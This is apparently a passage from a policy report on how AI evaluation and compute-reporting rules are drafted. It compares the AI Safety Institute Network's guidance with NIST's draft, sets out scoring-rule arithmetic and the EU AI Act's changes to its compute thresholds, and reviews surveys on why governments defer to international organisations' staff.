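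The Network's writers departed most clearly from the American draft in their treatment of capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings until a model shows the abilities the evaluator wants to measure. They noted that NIST calls this "performance optimisation", but used the British institute's term and referred readers to its blog post on the subject. They also gave elicitation as an example of where they wanted to offer more specific help than existing guides.

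The guidance suggests that evaluators first look at the model's behaviour on two to five questions, then adjust their prompts on one set of questions and take the reported score from another. Keeping the sets apart prevents evaluators from tuning the prompts to the questions used for the score, but it can make the score much less precise. On a test of 100 questions, the recommended percentages might leave only 25 for the final score. If the model gets about half of them right, the 95% margin of error is roughly 20 percentage points either way, compared with 10 points for the full hundred. According to a footnote, the percentages are a rule of thumb and a large test doesn't need them.

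The writers made other changes, some because they chose to cover less than NIST did. For instance, DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), an article on a French-language Swiss site, describes NIST's advice on "canary strings". These are unique sequences of characters that evaluators add to a test so they can later check whether a model saw it during training.

| Subject | In the earlier texts | In the July guidance |
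|---|---|---|
| Reporting results | NIST's draft has a part on it; the February consensus asks for a separate account of each evaluation and headline findings that non-specialists can understand | No part on reporting, and interpretation of results is out of scope |
| AI agents | NIST's draft covers them | Out of scope, with a reference back to NIST |
| Models that have already seen the test | NIST's draft recommends canary strings | Recommends keeping questions or answers private |
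| Languages and cultures | The February consensus asks evaluators to consider both | No guidance |

The omission of languages is the most surprising, because the members had agreed on the principle five months earlier. In February, AISI justified the principle by saying that safeguards may work differently depending on where and how people use a system. The July guidance doesn't cover safeguard testing, so its writers may have thought the principle belonged in a later document. But capabilities can also vary by language. A model that answers medical questions well in English may answer them badly in Swahili. The institutes of Japan, Kenya and South Korea had an obvious reason to want the principle kept and, as members, could have asked for it. The published texts don't show whether they asked and were refused, agreed to wait, or never noticed the omission.

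The bibliography gives some idea of whose work the writers consulted. Of its 27 entries, three are from NIST, three from the British institute, two from Singapore's media and technology regulator and one from the European Commission, and another is joint work by British and American staff. None comes from the institutes of the other six members. Those institutes may have contributed a great deal in meetings, so this is at most evidence that they had less written material ready to use.

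Most of the online sources in the bibliography have the same access date, 27 March 2026, which suggests that drafting was under way while NIST was still collecting comments on its own draft. One of those sources is a Singaporean framework dated 20 May, so somebody revised the list later without correcting the access date. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), sent to NIST on 31 March, the last day for comments, reported its researchers' findings on the reliability of AI agents. In July the Network was still citing the January version. Unless American staff passed on what they had learned, the other members were working from a draft that NIST had not finished correcting.

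### Why scope is a decision of substance

The July guidance excludes red-teaming, tests of agents, human uplift studies (which measure how much a model helps people) and propensity tests (which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way).

Suppose a health ministry hires an evaluator to find out whether a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The evaluator follows the guidance, gives the model 500 multiple-choice questions on virology, and reports that it got 90% right. The evaluator can truthfully tell the minister that the test followed international best practice, but the ministry has learned only that the model is good at virology questions. It would need an uplift study to learn whether an amateur could use the answers in a laboratory, red-teaming to learn whether a persistent user could talk the model out of refusing, an agent test to learn whether the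 model could order the materials by itself, and a propensity test to learn how often it would volunteer dangerous advice.

The Network's guidance acknowledges these limits. It advises evaluators to combine automated tests with other kinds, and warns that automation can create "selection pressure" towards whatever a machine can easily score. But officials buying an evaluation may ask only that it follow the guidance, which covers just automated tests.

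The two leading institutes described the scope of the San Diego talks differently. NIST said they were about best practices in automated evaluations, while AISI said they were about best practice in evaluation, without mentioning automation. By July the narrower scope had prevailed, possibly because CAISI had hosted the meeting and had a draft on automated testing almost ready. The stated reason, that new evaluators are likely to start with automated tests, may also be true. CAISI can't have dictated the scope entirely, since its own draft covers agents and the Network's doesn't.

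Gaps in the guidance also benefit those who have already written material that could fill them. For uplift studies, the Network refers readers to RAND, an American research organisation. For agents, it suggests NIST's draft, academic papers and a protocol from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. AISI expects the Network's members to pay particular attention to agents in their next round of guidance.

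NIST has meanwhile started on uplift. On 24 November 2026 it released another draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments due by 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term American agencies must use in place of "AI" under a recent executive order, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. If the Network takes up uplift next year, American staff will again have a text ready before anyone else has to write one.

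### One model, four scores

Averaging several attempts, rather than counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeds, can change both the scores of two models and which one looks better. In an invented test of 100 questions, Model A always solves 30, never solves another 30, and has a one-in-five chance on each attempt at the remaining 40. Model B always solves 45 and never solves the other 55.

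If a model solves a question with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For Model A's 40 uncertain questions and five attempts, this is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Model A should therefore solve about 27 of them at least once, and its score would be 57%. An evaluator who averages across the attempts would expect 8 of the 40, for a score of 38%.

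| How the evaluator scores each question | Model A's expected score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all attempts | 38% | 45% |
| Solved if at least three of five attempts succeed | 32% | 45% |
| Solved if any of five attempts succeeds | 57% | 45% |
| Solved if any of ten attempts succeeds | 66% | 45% |

Model B is better under the first two rules and worse under the others. If a government required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 50%, whether Model A's developer had to provide them would depend on the scoring rule.

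The sensible scoring rule depends on how people will use the model. A hacker trying to break into a computer can test each suggestion and discard the failures, so one success in ten may be enough. A patient asking about a drug interaction can't easily tell which of ten answers is right, so an average would be more informative.

The Network's guide leaves this choice to evaluators, who should pick a method that suits what they are measuring and document it. That is reasonable advice for a guide with so many uses, but it means that two institutes can follow it and rank the same models in opposite orders. If the guide had made averaging the default, most evaluators would probably have used it, and models like Model A would usually look less capable. An early draft containing that default, and a record of who asked to remove it, would be much better evidence of influence than the shared headings.

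### Singapore's route through ISO and IEC

Singapore has taken its testing methods to a different international body. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), whose work appears in the Network's bibliography, had already developed a set of testing tools called the AI Verify Toolkit and a "Starter Kit" for testing applications built on language models. It also ran a trial programme for AI assurance. Singapore then used this work as the basis for a proposed international standard on benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8 (IMDA and EnterpriseSG, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026).

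The proposal was on the agenda when SC 42, the AI committee of ISO and IEC, met in Singapore from 20 to 24 April 2026. IMDA and EnterpriseSG organised the meeting and expected more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts. They also arranged workshops around it, including one with ANSI, which holds SC 42's secretariat, to teach officials from South-East Asian countries about AI standards. Such training could make those countries better at challenging a draft or more inclined to trust the people who taught them.

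Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Puts Forward New International Standard of Testing for Generative AI Systems* lists the project as an "AWI TS", an approved work item for a technical specification. This means members have agreed to the project but not to its text. A technical specification is more provisional than a full international standard, although Singapore's press release understandably calls the project a standard. ISO and IEC often use technical specifications while a subject is still developing.

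Proposers normally supply a first draft or an outline, so Singapore's officials probably began with a drafter's advantage. They will keep it only if the other experts don't rewrite the text. Once SC 42 publishes the specification, researchers can compare it with the Starter Kit to see how much survived.

The project also covers red-teaming, which the Network left out. Singapore made its proposal at least three months before the Network published its guidance, so the dates don't fit the explanation orchestration theory would suggest, that staff took the subject to another organisation because the Network wouldn't deal with it. The Singaporeans may have been working in both organisations at the same time.

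The Network's guidance refers readers to Singapore's Starter Kit three times, and ISO/IEC 42119-8 also builds on the Starter Kit. If the two international texts give the same advice on how to check an automated grader, a government might take this as independent confirmation from two expert bodies, even though both followed the Starter Kit.

American officials have tried a similar approach. In 2025 NIST released an outline of a "zero draft" on AI testing, meant as an overarching framework that would fit with current and future ISO/IEC standards. A national agency that writes such a framework can affect what the other standards have to cover, even if it doesn't write them.

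### Influence through drafting, or ordinary reuse

NIST describes the borrowing as a success for American policy. It says the February consensus "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts", and that CAISI takes part in the Network to promote practices that, among other things, "reflect American values". NIST has an obvious reason to exaggerate its influence, since the Secretary of Commerce set CAISI's task and will want results. But Britain's AISI had less reason to flatter the Americans, and it also singles out NIST AI 800-2 as the most notable text that the July guidance builds on.

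A more mundane explanation is that other institutes used the American draft because it was recent, public and written by people who had tested advanced models. These institutes had small staffs and a few months to produce something, so ignoring it would have been foolish. They credited NIST, and much of what they took is ordinary scientific practice, such as running a small trial before an expensive one, which seems to have little to do with American values.

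The borrowed passages fit both explanations, which differ over what the members would have written without NIST's draft. If they would have written much the same guidance, the draft saved time but changed little. If they would have started with agents or kept the advice on languages, having a text ready gave the Americans real influence.

Publication dates are also an uncertain guide to who borrowed from whom. CAISI's staff discussed evaluation methods with the other institutes in December, and NIST released its draft the following month. Some ideas that look American may have come from a Canadian or Japanese researcher in San Diego. The British and American institutes were also writing papers together by then, so they may have developed a few of the ideas jointly.

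Ordinary reuse probably explains most of the shared wording. The case for influence is stronger on the choice of subject, where the Network ended up close to the American draft, and on capability elicitation, where it preferred the British approach. An institute that accepted either text may have checked it and agreed, or may have trusted NIST's or AISI's expertise without checking. The drafts that circulated between February and July, with each member's comments, could help show which happened.

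Even those drafts might not show staff acting independently of governments. CAISI's staff were supposed to advance American interests, so steering the Network towards an American text would have been part of their job. The comparison is therefore better evidence of which countries' institutes have influence than of whether staff can get something their own governments don't want. The British case is a little more promising, because AISI's researchers had real discretion if they preferred the elicitation method for scientific reasons and ministers had no view on it. But nobody has published evidence of what the ministers thought.

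### The developers' own standards body

AI companies may soon compete with governments in setting evaluation standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027 without government oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Much of this rests on unnamed sources, but OpenAI has confirmed that it is working with the other two companies on the idea, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

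The companies used FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers, as their model. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed something similar in July 2026, but wanted the American government to back it. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes his version, in which a board with a majority of independent members would oversee tests for cyber, biological and "deception" or agentic risks. Developers would at first submit their models for review voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Stan reports that the companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

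Such a body could write more detailed protocols than the Network has. Its staff would presumably have early access to the models, and Hassabis wanted it to have enough money, mostly from industry, to hire leading technical experts. The Network can only recommend its protocols, but this body could also give people a reason to use the ones it wrote, because auditors would have to learn them to get certified.

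The worry is that companies would be writing the tests for their own models. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, CNA reports. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the example of the two models shows how a developer could benefit from helping to write a test without anyone cheating. Staff paid by Model A's developer could choose to average across attempts, defend the choice on sound scientific grounds, and keep the model below a 50% threshold.

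Companies already have some influence over the governments' texts. NIST acknowledges that its draft reflects CAISI's experience evaluating models with leading American AI organisations. If the new authority's staff finish a protocol for testing agents before the Network does, the institutes will have the same practical reasons to borrow from it as they had to borrow from NIST.

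## How compute-reporting rules changed between draft and final text

A compute-reporting rule has the force of law, unlike the Network's guidance on testing, which developers can ignore. No worldwide body appears to have adopted such a rule. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed ideas for AI treaties and found compute thresholds only in proposals. These ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousand-fold difference that would leave treaty drafters with a lot to decide. An agreement still looked distant in October 2026. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Finland and Norway were leading an initiative, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety, but that the United States opposed international regulation.

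The EU has a binding rule, and its AI Office published draft guidelines for applying it three months before the final version. The two texts are direct evidence of how staff write AI rules, but they are a poor guide to what an ordinary secretariat could do, because the Commission has legal powers that such a secretariat lacks.

### What the AI Act settles and what it leaves open

Under Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The provider (usually the company that developed the model and put it on the EU market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The Act classes such models as posing "systemic risk", and their providers must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the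 models secure. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The provider's extra duties continue while the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as posing a systemic risk if it finds that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters and the number of registered users.

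Article 51 lets the Commission adjust the threshold without a new Act. It does this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that the European Parliament or the Council can block but cannot amend.

The Act left officials to answer other questions. It does not give a compute figure for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, or explain when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider. It gives only a few examples of the computation that counts towards 10^25. Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on putting the Act into practice, and the AI Office addressed these questions in them.

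### Three months of changes

The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) appeared on 22 April and invited comments until 22 May from companies, civil society, academics, public authorities and other experts. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre supplied scientific evidence and set up a pool of experts to advise on classifying models. On 30 June the Commission presented a revised version of the guidelines to the member states' representatives on the European AI Board. It published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) on 18 July. Formal adoption had to wait for translations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025).

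The member states could comment on the text, but the Commission could approve it without their votes. The table shows the main changes to the compute provisions. Pre-training is the large first training run that gives a model its general abilities. Synthetic data is training material generated by another AI model or an earlier version of the same one.

| | April draft | July guidelines |
|---|---|---|
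| When a model normally counts as general-purpose | Above 10^22 FLOP, if it generates text or images | Above 10^23 FLOP, if it generates text or speech, or makes images or video from text |
| When a company that modifies a model normally becomes a provider | It uses more than a third of the relevant threshold | It uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original model |
| Synthetic data | Counts, but providers may use reasonable estimates if exact figures are impractical | Counts, including discarded data, unless the data is publicly accessible |
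| Precision | Approximations that change the result by less than 5% are acceptable | The estimate should be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement |
| What to estimate before pre-training begins | Compute for pre-training | All the compute that will count towards the threshold |

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. But the Commission alone enforces these duties and has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so providers have good reason to follow them.

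### Why 10^22 became 10^23

According to a recital, which helps to interpret the Act, a model is general enough to count as general-purpose if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers it adjusts as it learns) and was trained on "a large amount of data". The legislators did not define "large", so staff had to define it.

Both versions of the guidelines use a common approximation for language models:

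FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with one billion parameters, 10^22 FLOP corresponds to about 1.7 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and 10^23 to about 17 trillion. By raising the threshold, the Commission in effect defined a "large" amount of data as ten times what its staff had suggested in April.

The AI Office based its April figure on four unnamed models with 1 to 3.8 billion parameters, which used about 3 × 10^21, 2 × 10^22, 7.5 × 10^22 and 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The July guidelines drop the two models that used the least compute, keep the other two, and add six new ones, all above 10^23 FLOP. The median compute rises roughly threefold, from about 5 × 10^22 to about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, while the threshold rises tenfold.

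The Commission explained in a footnote that academic groups or non-profits had trained some of the April examples purely for research, so they did not represent the models the Act was meant to cover. That explanation is reasonable, but staff could have defended the higher figure without replacing any of the examples, since two of the four April models were closer to 10^22 and two were closer to 10^23. The examples narrowed the range, but someone still had to choose a round number within it.

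The choice of threshold affected many developers. The Stack reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, had identified at least 201 models at the 10^23 level and another 126 that might reach it. A threshold of 10^22 would have covered more, probably including many from smaller companies. Providers of general-purpose models have to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, although open-source releases are exempt from some of these requirements.

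The final text did not keep the AI Office's draft figure of 10^22. The office's staff may have wanted that figure but been persuaded by the comments or overruled by their superiors. Or they may have published a low figure to find out who would object. The version that the Board saw on 30 June would show whether the figure had changed before the governments discussed it.

Industry lobbying could explain the higher threshold, but it explains some of the other changes less well. The July text covers models that generate speech, which the April draft did not presume to be general-purpose, and it requires developers to include more computation in their first estimate.

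### Modifying someone else's model

The rule for modified models became more lenient. Under the April draft, a company would normally become a provider if it used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP to modify a general-purpose model, a third of the 10^22 threshold. For a model with systemic risk, the figure was about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Suppose a company trains an existing model on another 10 billion tokens of medical text. If the model has 10 billion parameters, this takes about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, which is too little to have made the company a provider under the April draft. If the model has 400 billion parameters, the same text takes about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and the company would have become a provider. The July test avoids this outcome by comparing the compute used for the modification with the compute used for the original training. If the larger model took 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the company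 could use up to 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP to modify it before becoming a provider.

The Commission defended the change by arguing that a relative test treats large and small models equally. This is a good technical argument, but it also favours companies that build on other people's models. The published texts do not show whether staff thought of the argument themselves or took it from a company's comments.

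The redrafting also removed a safeguard for models that cross the systemic-risk threshold only after modification. For example, a developer might train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, and a second company might modify it with another 2 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25. In April, the AI Office proposed that the second company should take on the systemic-risk duties if it knew how much compute the original training had used, or could reasonably be expected to know. Staff pointed out that otherwise nobody would have assessed those risks, since the original developer had no duty to do so.

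The July guidelines contain no equivalent condition. The second company would not normally become a provider, because 2 × 10^24 is less than a third of 9 × 10^24. A model above 10^25 might therefore reach the market without anyone notifying the Commission, though the Commission could still designate the model if it learned about it. The guidelines don't explain why the condition disappeared, and staff may have left it out by accident when they rewrote the one-third test.

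### One training run, counted four ways

Imagine a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens. Its training uses

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is 4% below the threshold. Suppose that the developer also spent 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP generating synthetic data. Generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on one, so a model of the same size could have produced 750 billion tokens with this compute. The developer then kept the best tenth and discarded the rest.

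| What the developer counts | Total | Must it notify the Commission? |
|---|---|---|
| Training only | 9.6 × 10^24 | No |
| Training, plus the synthetic data it kept | 9.66 × 10^24 | No |
| Training, plus all the synthetic data it generated | 1.02 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Training only, because it published all the synthetic data | 9.6 × 10^24 | No |

(The 4 trillion tokens already include the synthetic data used for training, so the table adds only the cost of generating it.)

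The July guidelines require developers to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, including data they discard, unless the data is public. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count all 100, because it needed them to find the ten. The April draft allowed developers to estimate how much synthetic data had been discarded, since they might not know, particularly if they had bought the data from someone else.

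The timing of notification also changed. Under the April approach, this developer would have estimated only its pre-training compute before starting its main run. If that came to 9.6 × 10^24 or less, it would not have had to notify the Commission yet, but it would have had to keep monitoring the total. Under the July guidelines, it should include the compute for the synthetic data in its first estimate and then notify the Commission within two weeks, so officials might hear about the model months earlier.

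The exception for public data is harder to defend when the developer generated the data itself. The Commission's reason is that developers may be unable to tell synthetic text from other text on the internet. That makes sense for a company that has scraped billions of web pages, but a company that generated the data knows how much compute it used. A developer just above the threshold could fall below it by publishing its synthetic data, without changing the model.

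The 30% margin may matter more than any of this. The synthetic data in the example adds about 6% to the total, but an estimate can be off by 30% either way, so an honest one anywhere from about 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.43 × 10^25 could be on the wrong side of the threshold. Providers have to document their assumptions, so they can't simply pick the answer they like. Still, a company that would rather not report has more room to estimate below the threshold than if the Commission had required greater precision.

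These details do not matter for models far above the threshold. The German article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites an estimate by Austria's regulator that Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3 405B. No plausible way of counting would bring that below 10^25.

### The American order and the OECD's statistics

The first US reporting rule would not have covered Llama 3 405B. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Scholefield and colleagues note that the order let the Secretary of Commerce change the threshold later. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The order is less useful than the EU guidelines for studying staff influence, because the White House did not publish a consultation draft to compare with the final text.

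The OECD, by contrast, measures how much computing capacity countries have available for AI so that governments can plan investment. It does not require developers to report training runs. Its staff still have to decide what to count. For example, including private data centres as well as public ones could move a country up or down a ranking. A government may buy more chips to avoid the embarrassment of a low ranking, but no rule requires it to.

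### Is compute a good measure of risk?

Critics object that training compute is a poor measure of what a model can do, let alone how dangerous it is. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* argues that an efficient model below the threshold could have more dangerous capabilities than an inefficient one just above it. Capabilities have tended to increase with compute, but that pattern could weaken. Better training methods also make any fixed threshold less effective. If researchers halve the compute needed for a given level of capability, a model that would have needed 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP needs only 7.5 × 10^24, and its developer no longer has to report it.

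The usual reply is that compute is an "initial filter", a phrase that Scholefield and colleagues take from Heim and Koessler's work on compute thresholds. Regulators use it to decide which models to examine, and then judge the risk by other means. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, when nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities. The Commission itself calls compute an "imperfect proxy", but the alternatives also have problems. There is no standard way to measure the quality of training data, and the AI Office concluded in April 2025 that benchmarks were still too immature to reliably determine which models were general-purpose.

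The reply is convincing as long as someone keeps the filter up to date. Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators might need to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that the EU's threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months. The AI Office may then spend much of its time on models that are no longer among the most advanced, while smaller and more efficient ones escape attention.

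Some of the mismatch between compute and risk comes from the counting rules. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, so that it acquires some of the larger model's abilities with relatively little compute. The April draft had no rule for this. Under the July guidelines, the compute used to train the larger model does not count towards the smaller one's total. A company could train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and distil it into a second model using 8 × 10^24 FLOP. It would have no automatic duty to notify the Commission about the second model, even if that model was nearly as capable as the first.

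There is a practical reason to leave out the larger model's compute. If it counted, a start-up that distilled a popular model might exceed the threshold after a weekend's training, and it might not know how much compute the original had used. But the Commission was deciding which risks to examine as well as how to count compute, and it did so in one line of an annex.

### Delegated power or informal influence

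Most of the discretion here comes from delegated legal power. Legislators chose 10^25, told the Commission to write guidelines and made it responsible for enforcing the duties. When officials replaced 10^22 with 10^23, they were doing work the Act had assigned to the Commission, and they did it fairly openly. The AI Office published its first proposal, and the Commission gave reasons for several of the changes. An SC 42 editor who changes "should" to "shall" has much less formal authority and leaves much less of a public record.

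The Commission has the most power over the threshold when it does nothing, because the old figure stays until it proposes another. Governments in the Council can veto a delegated act, but they can't write one. Bertuzzi reports that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. If it did propose 10^26, the Parliament and the Council could accept or reject the figure but not amend it. The Commission may have a good reason to wait, since companies want to know which rules will apply to a model before they spend a year training it.

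The EU's legislators can also change the Act themselves. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that has applied since 27 July 2026, made several changes meant to simplify the Act, according to Mayer Brown (2026). This route is slower, but it lets the Parliament and the Council amend the Commission's text, as they did with the original Act.

Informal influence is more likely inside the Commission. The political leaders who approved the July guidelines probably did not check whether each of the eight example models made sense, or notice that a condition on modified models was no longer in the text. They would have relied on the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre. If staff there preferred a particular figure and chose the examples to fit it, that would be the kind of influence through expertise that Barnett and Finnemore describe. There is no evidence that they did, and outsiders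 can check the arithmetic in the published calculations.

Private conversations with developers will be harder to check. The guidelines encourage "close informal cooperation" between providers and the AI Office while a model is still in training. A company whose compute estimate is 9.8 × 10^24 might ring an official to ask whether synthetic data counts as publicly accessible if users have to register to download it. The guidelines do not cover this case. The official's reply could determine whether the company notifies the Commission, and other companies with the same question might never hear about it unless the AI Office publishes its answers.

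## Surveys and experiments on why governments defer to staff

Readers can't tell from the published compute guidelines whether the Commission's leaders checked the AI Office's calculations or took them on trust. Researchers can use surveys to ask officials which they did, and experiments to test whether people respond differently when one feature of an organisation or a piece of evidence changes. The studies below cover finance, agriculture and development aid, so applying their findings to AI bodies is an inference.

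### Asking ministries whose advice they check

In 2016 researchers at the University of Potsdam surveyed senior officials in ministries and central banks around the world. *The heart of bureaucratic power* (Liese, Herold and colleagues, 2021) uses the answers to examine why some secretariats have more expert authority than others. The survey covered four subjects in finance (banking regulation, debt management, monetary policy and tax) and four in agriculture (agribusiness, biodiversity, bioenergy and climate change). It asked about nine secretariats, including those of the IMF, the World Bank, the OECD, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks.

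The sample covered 121 countries, chosen to represent every UN region and income group. The researchers approached 932 officials and received 362 questionnaires from 106 of the countries. The response rate of 38% is high for a survey of busy senior people. Almost half of the respondents had worked on their subject for more than ten years.

For the main question, officials considered all the advice a secretariat had given on their subject in the past 24 months. They estimated how much of it their unit had taken into account because the unit saw the secretariat as an expert "whose policy advice can be considered without further examination". The scale ran from 1 (no advice) to 7 (all advice).

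This wording separates authority from persuasion. Officials should have given a low score if they checked the reasoning in an IMF paper on property tax and agreed with it, and a high score if they copied its main points into a briefing for the minister without checking them. Some officials may have understated how much they defer, because a high score meant admitting that they hadn't checked the advice. The question also covers only whether a unit considered the advice, which the ministry could still have rejected.

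The IMF had the highest average score. But the answers for most of the secretariats covered the whole scale, so a body that one ministry trusted almost completely had little authority in another.

### Effectiveness mattered more than impartiality

Liese and colleagues tested several explanations for these differences. Officials rated each secretariat's impact (its contribution to solving global problems), its impartiality between countries, and its objectivity (its freedom from bias towards particular values or ideologies). The researchers did not ask officials how much they knew, since few would admit to knowing little. Instead, they used the size of the country's economy, assuming that governments of smaller economies can afford fewer experts and depend more on outside advice.

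The table gives the estimated weight of each factor. A weight of 0.5 means that when a factor is higher by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers vary), expert authority tends to be higher by half a standard deviation, with the other factors held constant. The second model adds other reasons an official might have for listening.

| Factor | First model | With other motives added |
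|---|---|---|
| Perceived impact | 0.534 | 0.360 |
| Knowledge gap (smaller economy) | 0.180 | 0.155 |
| Perceived objectivity | 0.115 | 0.144 |
| Perceived impartiality | −0.039 (not significant) | −0.049 (not significant) |
| Advice matches national policy | – | 0.212 |
| Pressure from others to follow the advice | – | 0.123 |
| Organisation can coerce governments | – | 0.104 (weak evidence) |

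Perceived impact clearly outweighs impartiality. The standard errors in the first model imply a 95% range of about 0.45 to 0.62 for impact and −0.15 to 0.07 for impartiality. The ranges don't overlap in the second model either. The researchers also dropped impact from the model to check whether it was masking an effect of impartiality, but impartiality still made no significant difference.

They then split the answers into six groups, and impact had the largest weight in all of them. Impartiality still made no significant difference when a secretariat recommended something a government disliked, although that group had only 94 ratings. One might expect impartiality to matter most in that situation, because the official has to justify listening to the secretariat.

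This counts against the view that staff have authority mainly because they seem neutral, but it contradicts only part of Barnett and Finnemore's theory. They also wrote that a bureaucracy must be seen to serve a valued purpose, which is close to what Liese and colleagues call impact. Objectivity, the other half of neutrality, had a modest effect. An official may not mind much that the United States has more say at the IMF than Malawi, as long as the IMF's economics seem sound and its programmes seem to work.

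Impartiality may also matter in a way the survey couldn't detect, because the statistical models only compare officials who rated the same secretariat on the same subject. The models can help explain why one finance ministry defers to the IMF on tax more than another does, but not why ministries in general defer to the IMF more than to the UN's trade and development secretariat. If every official considered the BIS impartial enough to be worth reading, and would have ignored it otherwise, impartiality would be essential, but small differences above that minimum might have no effect. Ratings of impartiality did vary a good deal between countries, so this can't be the whole explanation.

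A bigger problem is that the same person rated impact and authority at the same time. An official who has relied on the World Bank for years has a reason to believe the Bank is effective, because relying on it would otherwise look foolish. Liese and colleagues reply that deference in one ministry is unlikely to change an organisation's impact on the world. That is true of actual impact, but they measured officials' opinions of that impact. Their statistical check found no sign that answering everything in one questionnaire had distorted the results, though they acknowledge the check's limitations. General goodwill towards an organisation would probably have raised its impartiality score too, so it does not obviously explain the difference between impartiality and impact.

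The measure of knowledge, the total size of a country's economy, is cruder. It ranks India as better informed than Norway, which may be right for the number of experts in a ministry. The researchers found that the measure closely tracks national research spending and scientific output, which supports it as a rough guide to a country's expertise, but officials in a particular tax unit could still know much more or less than the national average.

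### Authority on paper and in officials' eyes

*Mind the Gap?* (Busch, Heinzel and colleagues, 2020) used the same survey to examine whether organisations with more formal authority also have more authority in practice. It compared officials' answers about five bodies (the IMF, the World Bank, the OECD, the BIS and the FAO) with scores that other researchers derived from treaties and rules of procedure.

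On average, bodies with more authority on paper also had more in practice, but the match was much looser in individual officials' ratings. About 59% of ratings of bodies with high formal authority put them in the high group for practical authority, compared with about 40% of ratings of bodies with low formal authority. Knowing a body's formal authority therefore helps only a little in predicting whether a particular official will defer to it.

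The OECD's authority depended heavily on the subject. It ranked among the strongest authorities on tax, where it has a specialised centre and a long history, and near the bottom in the other fields where officials rated it. The BIS had far more authority on banking regulation than its formal powers would suggest. The World Bank also had more authority than its formal powers would suggest on banking regulation, debt and tax, while the FAO had less on bioenergy.

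These comparisons are rough. With only five organisations, one unusual body can change the pattern. The line between "high" and "low" is halfway between the highest and lowest scores, so a body just above it counts the same as one far above it. The formal scores also describe whole organisations, although the OECD's powers on tax may differ from its powers on other subjects. Still, the variation between subjects is evidence against the idea that a famous name is enough to make officials defer.

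### Would governments obey a fair organisation?

A government may trust a secretariat's advice and still break the rules the secretariat helped to write. *How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance?* (Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk, 2024) reports an experiment on what makes governments comply, but its respondents were staff of international organisations. The results therefore show what staff expect of governments rather than how willing governments are to comply.

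The researchers invited about 12,000 permanent staff at 35 organisations to take part between May and November 2021. Of these, 1,011 (8.4%) took part and 978 answered the experimental question. Such a low rate is not unusual for this group. *Incentivizing Responses in International Organization Elite Surveys* (2024) describes an experiment at the World Bank in which about 8% of people responded without an incentive and about 5% responded when offered the chance to win an Amazon voucher. Even so, staff who answer such surveys may be unusually interested in how their organisations work.

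Each person read a description of an imaginary organisation with enough money and staff to do its job. The researchers randomly varied four of its features, which gave 16 possible descriptions.

| Feature | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | In-house staff produce it | Staff produce it with outside experts |
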